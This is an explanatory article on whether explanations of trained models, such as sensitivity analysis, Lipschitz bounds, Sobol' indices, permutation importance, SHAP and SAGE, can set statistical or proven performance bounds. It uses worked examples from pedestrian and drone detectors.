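# Using explanations of a trained model to set limits on its performance

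## What is a performance bound, and how could an explanation help to set one?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images or flags tumours in X-rays. Engineers test such components before release, and they usually want the tests to give them a performance bound as well as a score. A performance bound is a limit on the error rate, or on some other measure, that holds under stated assumptions, either with a stated confidence or with certainty.

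Tests count the component's errors but do not show why it made them, or what it relied on when it got the answer right, so researchers have developed methods for explaining trained models. Some measure how the output changes when an input changes, some fit a simpler model that imitates the original, and some trace the calculation inside the network. Such an explanation can clearly help an engineer find a fault, but it is much less clear that it can help her estimate how often the component will fail, or prove an upper limit on how often it fails.

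### A pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the design, test results and full safety argument for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object ahead, software calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network compares the boxed part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. A few written rules also reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

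The operating domain of a learned component, known in aviation and automotive documents as the operational design domain, is the set of stated conditions under which its makers intend it to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow. It covers driving at 70 km/h or less on single-lane country roads with clear markings and no other traffic, in clear daytime weather. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at under 15 km/h.

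Borg's team followed the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which points out that risk and safety generally can't be measured directly from a model. Engineers therefore have to replace the safety need with something they can count. For SMIRK, the central requirement became that the component should miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. By convention, a box counts as a detection only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a distant child whom the network found but boxed badly can be scored as an error.

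On a separate set of verification images, the detecting network missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%. Excluding images with no pedestrian, the rate is 0.19%. Switching on the second network raised the misses to 2,927, or 3.2%, because it rejected real pedestrians along with the cones and pyramids it was meant to reject. It also reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

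### Estimates, bounds and limits

The 3.2% figure is an error rate estimated from the tests that Borg and colleagues ran. Another batch of images would give a somewhat different figure, and the estimate alone doesn't show how different.

A statistical upper bound adds that margin. An engineer calculates it from the test results using a procedure that, if repeated on fresh samples, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, or whatever other percentage she picks. Any percentage below 100 leaves some chance that the bound is too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a limitation that such bounds are correct only up to a confidence that the user chooses.

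A proven worst-case bound leaves no such remainder, because formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a specified set. For example, one might prove that the detector still reports the pedestrian in a given photograph after any brightening or darkening of its pixels by up to 2%. But the set has to be specified mathematically, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that for "every image of a child in light fog". Borg and colleagues restricted themselves to testing because they considered it substantially more mature than proof for networks like theirs.

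An operating limit is a condition beyond which nobody claims any performance. SMIRK has one at 80 metres. With both networks running, it missed children in 294 of 50,696 images inside that distance, about 0.6%, and in 4,035 of 16,838 images beyond it, about 24%. Setting the limit at 80 metres therefore allows a much stronger claim without improving the detector. A limit also protects people only if the system or its driver can tell when conditions fall outside it. Nightfall is easy to notice, but SMIRK's requirements also exclude pedestrians lying in the road, whom a camera might miss.

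### From failure counts to an upper bound

The usual statistical bound for counts of this kind goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Suppose an engineer runs n independent tests, each with the same unknown failure probability p, and sees k failures. The chance of seeing k or fewer is

P(at most k failures) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where C(n, i) counts the ways of choosing which i tests fail. The larger p is, the smaller this chance becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying models that answer only some of their inputs, describes the bound as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it.

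With no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, because a component with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all of them about 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate would do so less often. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms in software that detects machine-written text, gives 2,995 as the smallest number of failure-free tests sufficient for a 0.1% bound. It also warns against a common misreading of the 95%, which describes how the procedure performs over repeated audits, not the probability that this particular component's error rate lies below the bound.

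Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the zero-failure bound is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that no one in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and adds that a trial with no events does not show that the treatment is free of the effect. The exact formula gives these figures:

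| 95% upper bound wanted | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

SMIRK's requirements assume ten images a second, so a car could collect the three million images in the last row in about 83 hours of driving. Those images would not be three million independent tests, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same pedestrian in nearly the same place. If 3,000 clean frames came from 60 crossings, and the frames within each crossing passed or failed together, the engineer would have only 60 independent tests, and her bound would be 4.9%.

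A single failure in 3,000 independent tests raises the bound to 0.16%, and a plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 tests to reach 0.1%. The engineer can't simply keep testing until the figure looks right. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that an audit that stops when the results are favourable needs a different, sequential procedure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) observes that choosing the detector's threshold, the score above which it reports a pedestrian, after seeing the test results can make the reliability assessment too optimistic.

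The bound depends most on the assumption that the tests are a random draw from the inputs the component will meet in operation. Applying it to a different mix of inputs requires further argument. Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated crossings, and SMIRK braked in every one, though in two of them the pedestrian started so close that the car still hit them. From 25 clean results, the formula would give a bound of 11%, which is a weak guarantee for a brake, and these tests don't justify even that. The team chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, occurred together at least once, so they are not a random sample of what happens on roads. This is still a sensible way to look for faults, and it goes some way towards providing the evidence on all the defined operating scenarios that the University of York's *Verification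 of the learned model* calls for.

### The vocabulary of explanation

A local explanation, such as a map of the pixels that led the pedestrian detector to draw one particular box, concerns a single output. A global explanation, such as a ranking of what most affects the detector's output across all its images, concerns the whole model. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward separates models that are simple enough for people to understand directly, such as a short decision tree, from those that engineers explain after training. Many explanations made after training are approximations and can misdescribe the model.

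Reliance is how much a model's output or performance changes when someone alters an input or an internal part. Two models with similar scores can differ widely in their reliance on the same input or part. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. On patients held back for testing, one was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%. The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, which divides an output into shares credited to the inputs. Age and gender had almost no importance in one network and noticeably more in the other. A hospital could not have learned this from the accuracy figures, and the two networks might perform differently on much older patients.

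A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Objects appear on SMIRK's simulated roads only if a programmer adds them, so a network trained on pedestrians and empty roads could use the presence of any object as a shortcut for detecting pedestrians. Borg and colleagues found that they had to add images of cylinders, labelled as non-pedestrians, before the network could tell people from basic shapes.

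The same example shows the difference between fidelity and faithfulness, which are easily confused. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a simple imitation of a model (a surrogate model) reproduces the model's outputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Take the rule "if something upright stands on the road, report a pedestrian". On images where pedestrians are the only upright things, the rule would agree with a good detector almost every time, so its fidelity would be very high. But the detector might be responding to legs and shoulders, which would make the rule unfaithful, and only an image with a cylinder in it would show the difference.

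### Four routes from an explanation to a bound

An explanation can expose a dependence that breaks the sampling assumption. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the automotive standard ISO 21448 in which detection software ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data. The software would do well in tests on more walkers, and the resulting bound would be correct for walkers. If an explanation revealed how heavily the software depended on speed, an engineer could see that the bound does not cover skateboarders before the software encountered one. She would not have a new bound, but she would know which tests to run next.

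Explanations can also show how to divide the operating domain. Borg and colleagues broke their results down by condition and found that the detecting network missed the pedestrian in 165 of the 1,031 images where the pedestrian was partly hidden, or 16%. That count equals the total number of misses within 50 metres, which suggests that hidden pedestrians account for practically all of them. If so, the 0.18% is low largely because only about one test image in ninety shows a partly hidden pedestrian. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) varied conditions one at a time for another pedestrian detector, found that it failed systematically on children and did worse in fog, and concluded that the operating domain had not specified visibility precisely enough.

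In both cases people thought of the conditions themselves, but an explanation might suggest divisions nobody had thought of. Each part of the domain could then have its own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, similarly allows the rule of three for separate age and gender groups. If the error rate in one part is far too high, the engineer can instead exclude that part from the operating limit. Separate bounds require more testing. Ten parts with a bound of 0.1% each need 2,995 error-free tests per part, or about 5,300 per part if the engineer wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once.

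The third route is to examine the explanation in place of the model. An engineer can check every branch of a small decision tree against what she knows about roads, which she cannot do with the weights of a large network. Her conclusions about the tree apply to the network only as far as the two agree, and only on the kinds of input where someone has measured that agreement. She could avoid this limitation by using the tree in the car instead of the network, but McDermid and colleagues caution that readable models are less powerful than many alternatives and might not do the job well.

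Finally, an explanation can supply the structure for a proof. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels, so there are too many possible images for a proof to check one at a time. The proof has to handle them in large groups, and an explanation can show which images the network processes in the same way. A sound proof checks each step against the network's actual weights, so a mistaken explanation leads to a failed proof or a bound too loose to be useful, but not to a false bound.

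## What does sensitivity analysis show, and what limits can it set?

Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's output or error changes when its inputs change. An engineer can use it on a component whose workings she can't read, because she only has to change the inputs and record what happens. The kind of limit she gets depends on whether she varies the inputs near a single point or across the whole operating domain.

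### Gradients and the Lipschitz constant

A model's gradient at a given input gives the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly. The gradient's length is the fastest rate of change in any direction from that input. For example, the function Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3, with each input between −1 and 1, has a gradient of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2 and X3 when all three are zero, so X2 and X3 seem not to matter. But moving from there to the corner where all three equal 1 raises Y from 0 to 3 over a distance of about 1.73, while a maximum rate of 1 would limit the rise to about 1.73.

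A limit has to hold across the whole region, and the Lipschitz constant provides one. It is the smallest number L, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) defines it, for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

For a smooth function on a region like this one, L is the length of the longest gradient in the region. Here the gradient's length is √(1 + 4·X2² + 4·X3²), which reaches its maximum of 3 at the corners, so L = 3. If the output is 0.6 above the threshold for some action, no change to the inputs shorter than 0.6/3 = 0.2 can bring it below the threshold.

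A proven Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's output can change, in the worst case, for a given change in its input, but it does not limit the model's errors. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian has a Lipschitz constant of zero because its output never changes, yet it misses every pedestrian.

Suppose the engineer measures gradients at her test inputs and takes the longest one. Her figure can't be higher than L, which is the maximum over all inputs, and it will usually be lower. Even in this three-input example, a random point has only about a 0.3% chance of having a gradient longer than 2.9. But a guarantee needs a figure that can't be lower than L. If she used 2 instead of 3, she would declare changes of up to 0.3 safe when a change of 0.2 could be enough to cross the threshold.

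The shortfall can be much larger. If a model switches sharply between two outputs at a threshold far from the observed data, the gradients will be small at every observed point, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The CLEVER method uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the maximum from sampled gradients, but it gives no formal certificate either, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

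The engineer can calculate a certified upper bound on L from the network's weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is the bound, provided that the activation functions between the layers add no stretching. The calculation takes little compute, but the bound is usually loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. If each of 50 layers could stretch a difference by a factor of at most 1.5, the product would be more than 600 million. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the product as potentially extremely loose for deep networks.

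*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that calculating L exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known exact method stays practical as networks grow. Other tools calculate tighter certified bounds for a small region around one input, such as slightly altered versions of a single photograph.

### Dividing up the variance

Instead of looking for the steepest point, an engineer can ask how much of the output's variation across the whole domain comes from each input. Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', answer this for inputs that vary independently. The first-order index is

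S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, she holds X_i at one value and averages the output over all the other inputs. She repeats this for other values of X_i and measures how much the average varies. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y).

For the total index, the analyst holds the other inputs fixed, measures how much the output varies as X_i varies, and averages the result over the settings of the other inputs. The index therefore includes every effect X_i has in combination with other inputs.

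In the example, let the inputs be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that each has variance 1/3. The term X1 contributes 1/3 to the variance of Y, and the term 2·X2·X3 contributes 4 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 4/9, for a total of 7/9. With X2 held at any value, Y averages to zero over the other inputs, because X1 and X3 each average to zero, so S2 is zero. The total index of X2 is 4/9 divided by 7/9, or 4/7.

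| Input | First-order index | Total index | Upper bound on the total index from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3/7 (0.43) | 3/7 (0.43) | 0.52 |
| X2 | 0 | 4/7 (0.57) | 0.69 |
| X3 | 0 | 4/7 (0.57) | 0.69 |

X2 and X3 together produce more than half of the variance, but an engineer who started with all inputs at zero and varied them one at a time would conclude that only X1 mattered. The total indices add up to more than 1 because the joint effect of X2 and X3 is counted in the total index of each.

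The indices also depend on the mix of inputs. If the engineer's tests covered only values of X3 between −0.1 and 0.1, the total index of X2 would fall from 57% to about 1.3%. The function would be the same, and X2 would still matter just as much at larger values of X3.

### Two limits from the total index

Suppose the engineer replaces the value of X_i with a fresh random draw and leaves the other inputs alone. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, give an identity from which it follows that the average squared change in the output is exactly 2·Var(Y)·T_i. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

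P(|change in Y| ≥ t) ≤ 2·Var(Y)·T_i / t².

For X2 in the example, the average squared change in Y is 8/9, so a redraw changes Y by 2 or more in at most 22% of cases. The true figure is about 5.7%. The bound is loose because it uses only the average and would hold for any function with the same average. It also limits only how often large changes happen, so it can't rule out a rare but very large one.

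Estimating total indices can take a great many runs of the model. The bound in the last column of the table needs only gradients. Sobol' and Kucherenko showed that for an input uniform over a range of length r,

T_i ≤ r² · E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] / (π² · Var(Y)).

The proof fixes every input except X_i and subtracts the average, which leaves a function of X_i alone whose mean is zero. The average distance of such a function from zero can't be large unless the function is steep somewhere, and a Poincaré inequality makes this limit precise. For X2, the gradient is 2·X3, its average square is 4/3 and r is 2, so the limit is 0.69, while the true value is 0.57. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the proof to other distributions.

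Here, sampled gradients do give an upper limit, because the formula uses the average of their squares, not their maximum. The engineer still has to allow for sampling error in that average, and her figure would be too low if her samples missed a very steep region.

Lamboni and colleagues tested the approach on a standard function with 20 inputs. Estimating the Sobol' indices took 4.4 million runs, while estimating the gradients took 210,000. For one uniform input, the upper bound was 0.675, although the total index was only 0.069. For an input with an exponential distribution, the bound was 7.98, which is useless because no total index can exceed 1. But for several inputs with almost no influence, the bound was also close to zero. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) therefore treats such bounds as a way to screen inputs with little computation. An engineer can set aside an input with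 a low bound, but she can't conclude that an input matters because its bound is high.

### From the output to the error rate

These limits all concern the output, which can change a lot without becoming wrong. A detector whose confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.80 may still make the car brake. To measure the effect on performance, the engineer also needs the correct answers for her test examples.

To measure permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, the engineer shuffles the values of one input among the test examples, leaves everything else in place, and records how much the average error rises. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that for a perfect predictor and squared error, the permutation importance of an independent input is 2·Var(Y)·T_i, where T_i is the input's total index. This is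 the same quantity as in the Markov bound. Shuffling X2 in the example would therefore raise the average squared error by 8/9, so permutation importance includes the joint effect that the first-order index leaves out.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of a difference. They define model reliance as the expected error after switching an input between examples, divided by the expected error without switching. A value of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the input, and a value of 2 means switching the input doubles the error. To estimate the switched error, they combine each example's value of the input with the remaining data from every other example and average the error over all pairs.

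This is a standard type of average, so it has finite-sample bounds as long as the error on each example has a known maximum. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of 10,000 independent test examples, and on 20% after one input is switched. Its estimated reliance on that input is 20% / 5% = 4. Fisher and colleagues base their bounds on Hoeffding's inequality, which here gives 95% confidence that the true switched error is below 21.9% and the true original error is above 3.6%. If both hold, the true reliance is at most about 6.

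The 21.9% is a performance bound for one fault, in which the input stops carrying any information but still produces its usual range of values, like a radar that reports distances from unrelated scenes. It would not apply to a radar stuck at zero. The reliance figure is not a limit on how often the classifier fails in operation.

The simple form of the bound also covers only one model, which the engineer must choose before she sees the test examples. Reliance measured on one network may not hold after retraining, as the two ventilator networks that McDermid and colleagues trained illustrate. To cover more than one model, Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance, the range of reliance among all models in a class whose error is close to that of a reference model. If the highest value in that range is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the input.

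They derive finite-sample bounds for this range too, but call the resulting intervals "impractically large" and use them only to justify the point estimates. They can calculate the estimated range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but leave the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, so the range is of little help with a pedestrian detector.

### Impossible cases

When inputs are related, shuffling one of them can create cases that never occur in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among the patients makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The model has no training data from which to learn the right predictions for pregnant men, so the measured importance depends largely on how it happens to behave in those cases.

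They demonstrated this on simulated data with ten inputs of known importance. Five inputs had equal effects, and two of those were strongly correlated. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models kept the right order because they continue in a straight line outside the data, which was correct in this simulation.

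One remedy is to shuffle an input only among examples that match on all the other inputs. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting measure conditional model reliance. Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs, so they also propose predicting the input from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. Borgonovo and colleagues object that this can still create points outside the data. They first transform each input to have a normal distribution, and prove that the new points then follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula correctly describes the correlations between inputs. An engineer would have to check that assumption before relying on the result.

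Hooker and Mentch also tested retraining the model without the input, or with a shuffled version of it. Retraining avoids impossible cases, and its rankings agreed with those from the conditional method. But it compares two models, and an engineer setting a limit for the component already in the car needs to know how that component behaves.

The conditional measures count only the information that an input adds to the others, whereas ordinary shuffling also counts information that the inputs share. Suppose a detector relies entirely on the left of two cameras that show nearly the same scene. Its conditional reliance on the left camera is low, because the right camera's image already contains most of the same information, but the detector would still fail if the left camera did. Combinations of inputs that never occur in good data may therefore be the ones to test when setting a limit on sensor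 faults, but they are irrelevant to a limit on normal operation.

### Sweeping an operating condition

Shuffling suits a model with a dozen named inputs better than one that takes camera images, because swapping one pixel between photographs would hardly change anything. For images, engineers instead vary a condition that affects the whole image, such as light level or blur, and measure performance at each level. The condition needs a numerical measure, preferably one the system can calculate while running. For pedestrian detection, *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses average brightness and the share of dark pixels for low light, and a standard measure of sharpness for motion blur.

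Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) ran a large sweep of this kind in *AegisBench*. They simulated nine conditions, including smoke, rain and low light, at three levels of severity on drone photographs from two search-and-rescue datasets. They trained three types of detector to find people in the images. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and then kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to during a mission.

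To simulate low light, they reduced the exposure by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. At 4.47 stops, which they compare to dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either dataset. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found only 2 of 759 people. An operator would have had no warning, because the detector's output is the same when it misses everyone as when the ground is empty.

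This shows that the operating limit must be at a brighter level than 4.47 stops below normal. To set it more precisely, an engineer would decide what share of people the detector must find, test more brightness levels, and choose the darkest one at which it still finds that share.

The choice of measure for the limit also matters. Smoke and dust at the highest severity reduced image contrast almost equally, yet on one dataset the same detector found 39% of people in smoke and only 6% in dust. A limit based on contrast alone would either allow the dust or needlessly exclude the smoke. Simulated darkness may also differ from real darkness. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors further on moderately darkened images, the share of people detected at the darkest simulated level rose by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to real night photographs.

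A limit set for one kind of object may not suit another. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of detectors for driving, performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, but by more at night. Performance on trucks fell by more than 80% in several cases in snow and at night.

### Confidence across many levels

Suppose an engineer tests 20 light levels and uses the binomial formula to calculate a separate 95% upper bound on the miss rate at each. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64%. She then sets her limit at the darkest level that passes, which makes levels that passed by luck especially likely to be chosen.

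She needs bounds that hold at all the levels at once. The simplest way is to divide the 5% risk equally among the levels, which means 99.75% confidence at each. For a 1% bound on the miss rate, each level then needs 597 tests without a failure, compared with 299 if there were only one level.

She can use fewer tests if she fixes the order of the levels in advance. She starts at the brightest level, works towards the darkest, and stops at the first level where the detector fails to meet the requirement. She can then use ordinary 95% bounds, with 299 tests at each level. She makes a false claim only if the detector passes at the first level where it is truly inadequate, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, an unlucky result at a bright level ends the procedure early.

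Vinaykumar and Kamasani calculated their 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the test images, which is a reasonable way to show uncertainty in a benchmark. Across their 168 combinations of detector, dataset and condition, about eight separate intervals would exclude the true value on average, even if each had exactly the stated confidence. Resampling would also be a poor way to set a limit on rare failures. If a detector misses nobody in 50 images, every resample of those images also contains no misses, so the upper bound on the miss rate is zero.

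None of this covers the light levels in between. Passing at one level would cover every brighter level if the detector only got worse as the light faded, but performance doesn't always change in one direction. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign and averaged the confidence of five detectors. In one rainy night scene with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average reached about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to about 0.55 at 13.55 metres, although the car was closer.

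### When conditions combine

Sweeping one condition at a time can miss joint effects, as varying X2 alone does when X3 is zero. In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a car with emergency lights at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded, and ran four detectors on the videos. The detectors' confidence stayed high when there was enough daylight, and also in the dark when the emergency lights were off, but it became unstable in the dark when the lights were on. Neither a sweep of light levels using ordinary cars nor a test of emergency lights at noon would have found this problem.

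Vassilev and colleagues looked for such effects in 972 simulated scenes, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles with four degrees of obstruction. One detector that they examined in detail gave the most variable results when thick fog coincided with a low sun. They required an average confidence of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance at 30 miles per hour on a dry road. Some failures occurred without a combination of conditions, as when an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather and confidence was close to zero at that distance.

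These results help define an operating domain, but they measure confidence, mostly in simulation, and don't give a failure rate for any scene. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of the 972 scenes would take about 290,000 error-free tests, even without correcting for the number of scenes tested. Ten levels of each of five conditions would give 100,000 combinations and require about 30 million tests.

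The engineer can use total indices to reduce the number of conditions in the grid, treating the conditions as inputs and the miss rate as the output. Suppose the miss rate varies across the domain with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and cloud cover has a total index of 0.05. By the Markov bound, redrawing the cloud cover would change the miss rate by ten percentage points or more in at most 0.4% of cases, so she might reasonably leave cloud cover out of the grid.

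That calculation assumes that the conditions vary independently, which real weather conditions don't, and that she has sampled them in realistic proportions. The 0.4% could also include every police car with its lights flashing on a dark road, so she should still test the combinations in which a miss would do the most harm.

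## What does a feature attribution measure, and when does it mislead?

A feature attribution scores each of a model's inputs by its contribution to one output or to the model's overall performance. An engineer who wants to know why a detector reported a pedestrian in a photograph can score every pixel and display the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. The meaning of the scores depends on how she calculated them, so a bright patch over the pedestrian's legs does not necessarily mean that the detector relies on legs.

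### Calculating the scores

The simplest attribution score is the gradient at the input, ∂f/∂x_i. For the function Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3 at the point (1, 1, 1), where Y is 3, the gradients are 1, 2 and 2. They are rates of change, so they don't add up to the output, and they can be close to zero for inputs that matter a lot. If a pedestrian detector's confidence has levelled off near its maximum, small changes to the pedestrian's pixels hardly affect it, but blacking them all out would lower it.

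The method of integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), all three inputs equal α along the line. The gradient for X2 is 2α, which averages 1, so X2 scores 1. X3 scores 1 by the same calculation, and X1 scores 1 because its gradient is always 1. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the outputs at (1, 1, 1) and at the baseline.

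SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earn more together than apart, and SHAP treats the inputs as the players. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. With d inputs, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out input i.

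This is the average change in the output when input i switches from its baseline value to its actual one, across every order in which the inputs could switch. In the example, X1 adds 1 in any order. Whichever of X2 and X3 switches first adds nothing, and the other then adds 2. Each switches after the other in half of the orders, so each receives 1.

Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. They are also linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's function. Gradients are linear but not complete.

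*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists five such properties and notes that only the Shapley value has all of them. One of them, symmetry, requires equal scores for two inputs that always add the same amount. If the second term in the example were 2·X2²·X3, neither X2 nor X3 would add anything without the other, and the Shapley value would still be 1 for each. Integrated gradients would give 4/3 to X2 and 2/3 to X3, because the output changes faster with X2 than with X3 along the line.

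### Choosing a baseline

| Method and baseline at (1, 1, 1) | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, no baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct, but each explains the output relative to a different baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1, 1), the scores explain why the output is 3 rather than 2, and X1 receives all the credit because it is the only feature that differs between the two points. The baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have an output of 0, yet X3 receives a score of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. Without a stated baseline, readers can't tell which difference in output a heatmap explains.

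The choice of baseline can matter for safety. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to a pedestrian's black coat, however much the detector relies on it.

Software for SHAP usually averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. It can fill in the missing inputs without regard to the ones already present, or use only values that occur together with them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions generally agree only if the inputs are independent. If the two cameras' images are identical and the detector uses only the left one, the first version gives all the credit to the left camera. The second divides it equally, because the right camera's image can also be used to predict the detector's output. An engineer setting a limit on sensor faults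 therefore needs the first version.

### Attributing performance

All of these scores explain a model's output, whether or not the output is right. Suppose the correct answer is always X1, but a badly trained model calculates X1 + Z, where Z is random noise with the same range as X1. Over many cases, the average size of the SHAP scores is the same for X1 and Z, although the model would be perfect without Z.

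Covert and colleagues' method, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss, a measure of its error. They define v(S) as the average loss when the model has no inputs minus the average loss when it has only the inputs in S. They average the model's predictions over the missing inputs. If X1 and Z are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error, SAGE gives X1 a score of 1/3 and Z a score of −1/3. The negative score means that Z makes the model perform worse.

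SAGE measures how much each input contributes to reducing a model's error, using the correct answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the scores add up to the reduction in error rate compared with a constant guess. For example, if a constant guess is wrong 40% of the time and the model is wrong 5% of the time, the scores add up to 35 percentage points. The engineer must already have measured both error rates to know that total, so SAGE doesn't give her a new bound on either.

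An input's score is also not an upper limit on the damage from losing that input. When the function X1 + 2·X2·X3 is the correct answer, the SAGE scores are 3/9, 2/9 and 2/9, which add up to the variance of 7/9. But if X2 alone is missing and the model averages over it, the average squared error rises by 4/9, because X3 is useless without X2. Shuffling X2 raises the error by 8/9. SAGE splits the credit for the 2·X2·X3 term equally between X2 and X3, so X2's score is too low to serve as a limit on the error from a sensor fault.

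Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores predict performance. They drew several thousand subsets of inputs for each of five datasets, retrained a model on each subset, and compared the model's loss with the total score of its inputs. The correlation was 0.99 for data on a bank's marketing calls, 0.86 for breast cancer subtypes and 0.49 for handwritten digits. Simple permutation tests did about as well on most of the datasets.

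In another experiment, they corrupted the bank's test data by adding one to the month number. Accuracy fell, and the month's SAGE score was much lower than on clean data. An engineer with labelled data would have noticed the lower accuracy without SAGE, but with the scores she would also have known which input to check.

### What a score says about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from a complete and linear method don't generally justify conclusions about how a small change in an input would affect the model's output. For example, a positive score for brightness doesn't by itself show that a little more light would raise the detector's confidence.

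When a function has a single input, completeness allows only one score, f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives both a score of 1 there. The gradient at x = 1 does distinguish them, since it is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example by proving that some model has any given combination of behaviour near x and score. They fix the behaviour near x and adjust the function further away to produce the required score. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because if a model responds to only one of them, that input's score must be the same as in the one-input case.

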